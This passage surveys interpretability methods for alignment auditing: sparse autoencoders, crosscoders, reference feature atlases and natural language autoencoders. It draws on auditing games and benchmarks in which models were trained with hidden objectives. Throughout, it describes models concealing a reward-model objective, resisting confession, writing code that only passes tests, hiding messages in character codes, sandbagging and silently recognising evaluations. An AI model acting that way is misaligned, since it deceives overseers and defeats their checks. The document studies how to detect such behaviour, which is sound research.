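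*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* clusters a model's continuations of a prompt using two descriptions of each one. The first represents the continuation's meaning, and the second is an attribution signature, which summarises how the model got from the prompt to that continuation. The clustering balances similarity of meaning, similarity of mechanism and the number of groups, and nobody has to specify an output of interest beforehand. Using both descriptions revealed kinds of continuation that clustering with only one missed.

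Suppose a model refuses some requests because of their content and others because of the user's nationality, with the same wording each time. Clustering the refusals by meaning would group them together, but clustering them by attribution signature might separate them. The behaviour must still appear in the auditor's sample. If it occurs in one in 1,000 continuations, a sample of 200 will contain no example 82% of the time.

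## Audits that used sparse dictionaries

In an auditing game, one group of researchers hides a fault in a model, and other groups who don't know what it is look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four teams for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the fault using SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the faulty behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find the fault.

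The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 features that reward models supposedly score highly, such as chocolate in recipes and answers that don't send people to a doctor. Further training taught it to produce 47 of these features and to conceal the reason. An auditor might notice one of them, such as chocolate in an odd recipe, but has to find their common cause to win.

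### What an SAE added to searching the training data

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. A single run won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. The researchers found that two kinds of tool were key to winning: interpretability tools, including an SAE, and semantic search, which finds training documents similar in meaning to a query.

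The SAE and semantic search may have helped the agent in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent could win with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but not with one trained on text that left out the documents about the Oxford study. An SAE comes with the texts that most activate each element. If these include the incriminating documents, the agent can find them by looking up the elements active on a chocolate recipe, much as it would with a search. Marks later acknowledged in a forum discussion that semantic search was a good baseline.

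Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably raise the win rate, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. Some of its elements did reveal individual preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents cited no element in their reports for the idea that reward models have known biases.

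Searching the training data works only if the agent looks in the right place. When it could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. When it could search the data from all stages, it mostly looked in the later ones and won less often. The game also favours search more than many real audits would, because somebody wrote documents describing the fault and put them in the training data. An accidental fault may have no such documents, and an outside auditor may not have access to the data.

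An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can work without the dictionary or the training data. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that stand out. For the auditing-game model, these included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another planted preference. Several of the top tokens were forms of "AI", which reflects the common theme, but an auditor who didn't already know the answer might learn little from that clue.

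### Elements that change during fine-tuning

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can also reduce the number of dictionary elements to read, as it did for clusters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training and looked for elements that had become more active.

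Several of these elements seemed to represent misaligned characters, or personas. Of these, a "toxic persona" element had the strongest effect on misalignment, and its activity also helped predict whether a model would be misaligned. The researchers already knew that the models behaved badly, but the SAE provided a possible explanation that nobody had to specify in advance. Experiments that changed the activations supported this explanation.

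If the SAE's training data come only from the original model, the dictionary may have no element for something the model learned during fine-tuning. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each element has a single amount, computed from both models' activations on the same text, and a separate direction for each model. If an element's direction is long in the fine-tuned model and has close to zero length in the original, the element may represent something new.

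Crosscoders can also make old things look new. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, point to research showing that an L1 penalty creates elements that misleadingly appear to belong to one model. In the original design, the penalty is

λ Σⱼ zⱼ (‖d₁ⱼ‖ + ‖d₂ⱼ‖)

where zⱼ is the amount of element j, and d₁ⱼ and d₂ⱼ are its directions in the two models. To see how this can go wrong, suppose a concept has length 0.4 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. Fix the amount at 1, set λ = 1 and measure the squared error in both models. The best direction for the fine-tuned model then has length 1.5, and the best one for the original has length 0. Keeping the full 0.4 would add 0.4 to the penalty and save only 0.16 in error. The concept looks new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

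The formula also allows one shared concept to turn into two elements. If the concept has length 2 in both models, a single element for it adds 4 to the penalty. Two elements, each with a direction in only one model, add 2 each, for the same total, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared element. BatchTopK removes both problems in these examples, because it doesn't penalise length and the two separate elements would take up two active places instead of one.

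### One dictionary for many models

A crosscoder has to be trained again for every new pair of models, and somebody then has to label its elements again. Wu and Che propose a "reference feature atlas", a dictionary that researchers train and label once on several models and reuse for later ones. An audit with the atlas works as follows:

1. Run the reference models on a text and compute one shared code, z, from their activations.
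2. Run the audited model on the same text and fit a linear map, D, that predicts its activations, h, from z.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the remainder, r = h − Dz.
4. Train a second, smaller SAE on the remainders.

For example, if h is (3, 4, 2) and the atlas predicts (3, 4, 0), the remainder is (0, 0, 2). The second SAE doesn't have to use elements to represent the first two numbers, so whatever is peculiar to the audited model should be easier to find.

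Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas of 65,536 elements without Mistral and another without Qwen, so that each could serve as an unfamiliar model to audit. They then fine-tuned copies of both to promote an invented dessert brand, to defend the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, or to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each copy, they ranked elements by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the behaviour than in control transcripts. On Mistral, they compared the atlas with two alternatives:

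| Method | Average rank of the first relevant element | Typical activity ratio, behaviour to control |
|---|---|---|
| SAE for the audited model | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 | 10.7 |
| SAE on the atlas remainders | 1 | 8.5 |

The atlas ranked a relevant element first every time on both Qwen and Mistral. Suppressing the top six directions while the models wrote their answers reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of responses to zero. But the atlas's top elements separated the two sets of transcripts slightly less well than the alternatives, as measured by the activity ratio.

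The ranking requires transcripts that already show the fault. An auditor with many answers recommending Lunaria Mousse, the invented dessert, would hardly need a dictionary to notice the promotion. The second SAE also trained on these transcripts. In the dessert audit of Mistral, 9,991 of its 17,056 token positions came from answers to the prompts that brought out the promotion, whereas the alternatives trained on 400 million tokens. Some of the atlas's advantage may come from the choice of training text. Training an SAE on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas's prediction would show how much that choice contributes.

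Wu and Che also looked for differences that nobody had planted. In Qwen's remainders, they found a group of elements for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave individual rights less weight. Suppressing this group lowered the share of political prompts that Qwen refused from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Answers to control prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed. None of the control prompts were political, so the test doesn't show whether the group represents this framing or political text more generally.

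The result also depends on the reference models. Wu and Che caution that if the panel contained models trained more like Qwen, the atlas might include the same elements, which would then no longer stand out. A fault that every reference model shares would not stand out either.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench compares SAEs with other tools on a much wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. To plant each behaviour, they trained on either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all.

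The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each setting had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total. These are some of the success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
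| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

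The SAE's best case was a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. Without extra tools, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw elements for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight runs. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one comparison in 100, but this example was picked from 56 models. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

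### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed elements for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to this behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked for the cheating. It had to work out the behaviour from the evidence, which is much harder than recognising that the evidence fits a known answer.

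Agents also neglected tools that could have helped. In two-thirds of the runs where they could give the model raw text to continue, they never did. With the three prompting tools in the table, agents succeeded no more often than by chatting alone, unless a helper model wrote the prompts. Other tools distracted them. After reading summaries of test conversations, agents asked the model about a third as many questions of their own and often pursued ideas from the summaries that turned out to be wrong.

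The benchmark therefore measures a package of dictionary, display and agent, and the SAE's package had several handicaps:

- The SAE came from the unmodified Llama, so it had no opportunity to learn an element for a planted behaviour. As with any single dictionary, a different seed might also have produced different elements.
- The agent could not choose which prompts the SAE read. If it suspected a bias about AI laws, it could not check which elements were active in an answer about one.
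- The tool ranked elements by how active they were, not by how much their activity had changed since fine-tuning. The original Llama was available for that comparison, which is the one that worked for OpenAI.
- A filter removed elements with labels about syntax or other low-level patterns. One of the planted behaviours was to hide messages in numerical character codes, and the filter could have removed the most useful elements for finding it.

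A better package might do better, but this is untested. The benchmark also included no clustering tool, so the result doesn't show how SAEs compare with clusters.

The benchmark contained an unintended fault. A language model read 11,060 of the agents' transcripts and found that some of the audited models ran past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, often enough to be found by reading them. The researchers traced it to a bug that had replaced answers with user messages in 11% of the training pairs for one of the methods used to train models not to confess. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

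Prompting does not always outperform other auditing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). The UK's AI Security Institute found that SAEs and linear classifiers were useful for identifying sandbagging in its game, but could be fragile and easily confused.

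### Replacing the dictionary with sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided the need to label elements by building the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses ordinary text as its code. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small squared error in the reconstruction.

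The verbalizer wrote nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained it to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's earlier style helped keep the text readable.

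In the auditing game, agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to training data. A typical winning agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The NLA was trained on the same kind of generic text as the SAE that didn't help.

This comparison is slightly uneven because the NLA, unlike the SAE, began as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brings out the model's hidden knowledge, which is what an auditor wants. But some of that knowledge could come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activation it is describing. Starting the verbalizer from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate these two sources. The results also depended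 on the layer, since an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models.

### Use in audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLAs' descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began its answer. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

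Researchers also used sparse dictionaries to check explanations suggested by other tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE element contributes to an output. An element for numbers ending in 91, which was already active while the model read the problem, contributed more to the answer than an element for numbers ending in 92, which came from the calculator's result.

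The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. But because a single description can flag a response, an error in one description out of 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. In real coding sessions, the method flagged two of 50. Experiments gave the measure stronger support. It fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and rose or fell as they steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test.

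These cases suggest that auditors can use NLAs to generate explanations and SAE-based tools to help test them. The cases fit Lindsey's account of a team moving away from breaking models into components, but all of them come from one company.

### What a good reconstruction proves

NLA descriptions often contain false details. On a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no comparable check for claims about what the model was thinking.

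Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this problem comes from the training objective. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half, so the reconstruction might be just as good if the second half said that the model was guessing the reader's social class. Training rewards a description for identifying the activation, whether or not it is right about what the activation does.

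Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report some contrary evidence. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model had been giving even numbers, which its instructions said would earn a reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

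Šekrst and Geld reply that the deleted claims were all about the input text, which is the part that identifies an activation. They accept that the second experiment connects the activation to the model's choice, but not that it shows the activation is a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way. Their main worry is that researchers can confirm an NLA's account of ordinary behaviour by other means, but often can't do so for hidden goals or deception, where auditors need the tool most.

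SAE labels have a similar weakness. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a label can predict where an element is active even when it describes only something correlated with the element's function. Unlike a paragraph describing an activation, though, an SAE label is tied to one fixed direction, which the auditor can change to see what happens.

The two parts of an NLA might also develop a private code, in which false statements carry information that only the reconstructor can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that private codes developed consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth.

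Even an accurate description may not give an auditor more information than the text does. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check for this in its tests. One test is whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reveal the native language of an essay's author. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 phrasings, to see whether it would have given the answer without the NLA.

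### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. The comparison with ordinary classifiers supports their claim about detection, but the audits give more mixed support for their claim about discovery. OpenAI's persona elements and the AI-regulation case in AuditBench are examples of useful leads that nobody had specified. In the auditing game, however, the generic SAE revealed parts of the answer but not their common cause, and on the Taboo models the logit lens often did as well as the SAE.

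Researchers who work on SAEs have lowered their expectations. In the forum discussion, a researcher from a team that had published negative results wrote that SAEs belong with clustering and other unsupervised methods, and probably won't find the "true" directions a model uses. Marks largely agreed, and was happy to call SAEs a tool for "fancy clustering" with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. On this view, an SAE can still suggest hypotheses, but it has to compete with methods that need fewer resources to find them.

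Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and saw more value in controlling a known problem when no data can isolate it. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the available data, labelled examples can't separate them. A person can still read the labels of the sparse autoencoder elements that the classifier uses and switch off the ones about gender.

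The auditor here already knows the concept but has no examples that isolate it, so this is neither discovery nor ordinary detection. The evidence for the method is weaker than it first appeared. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than expected. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since people willing to do so much interpretability work could collect better data instead.
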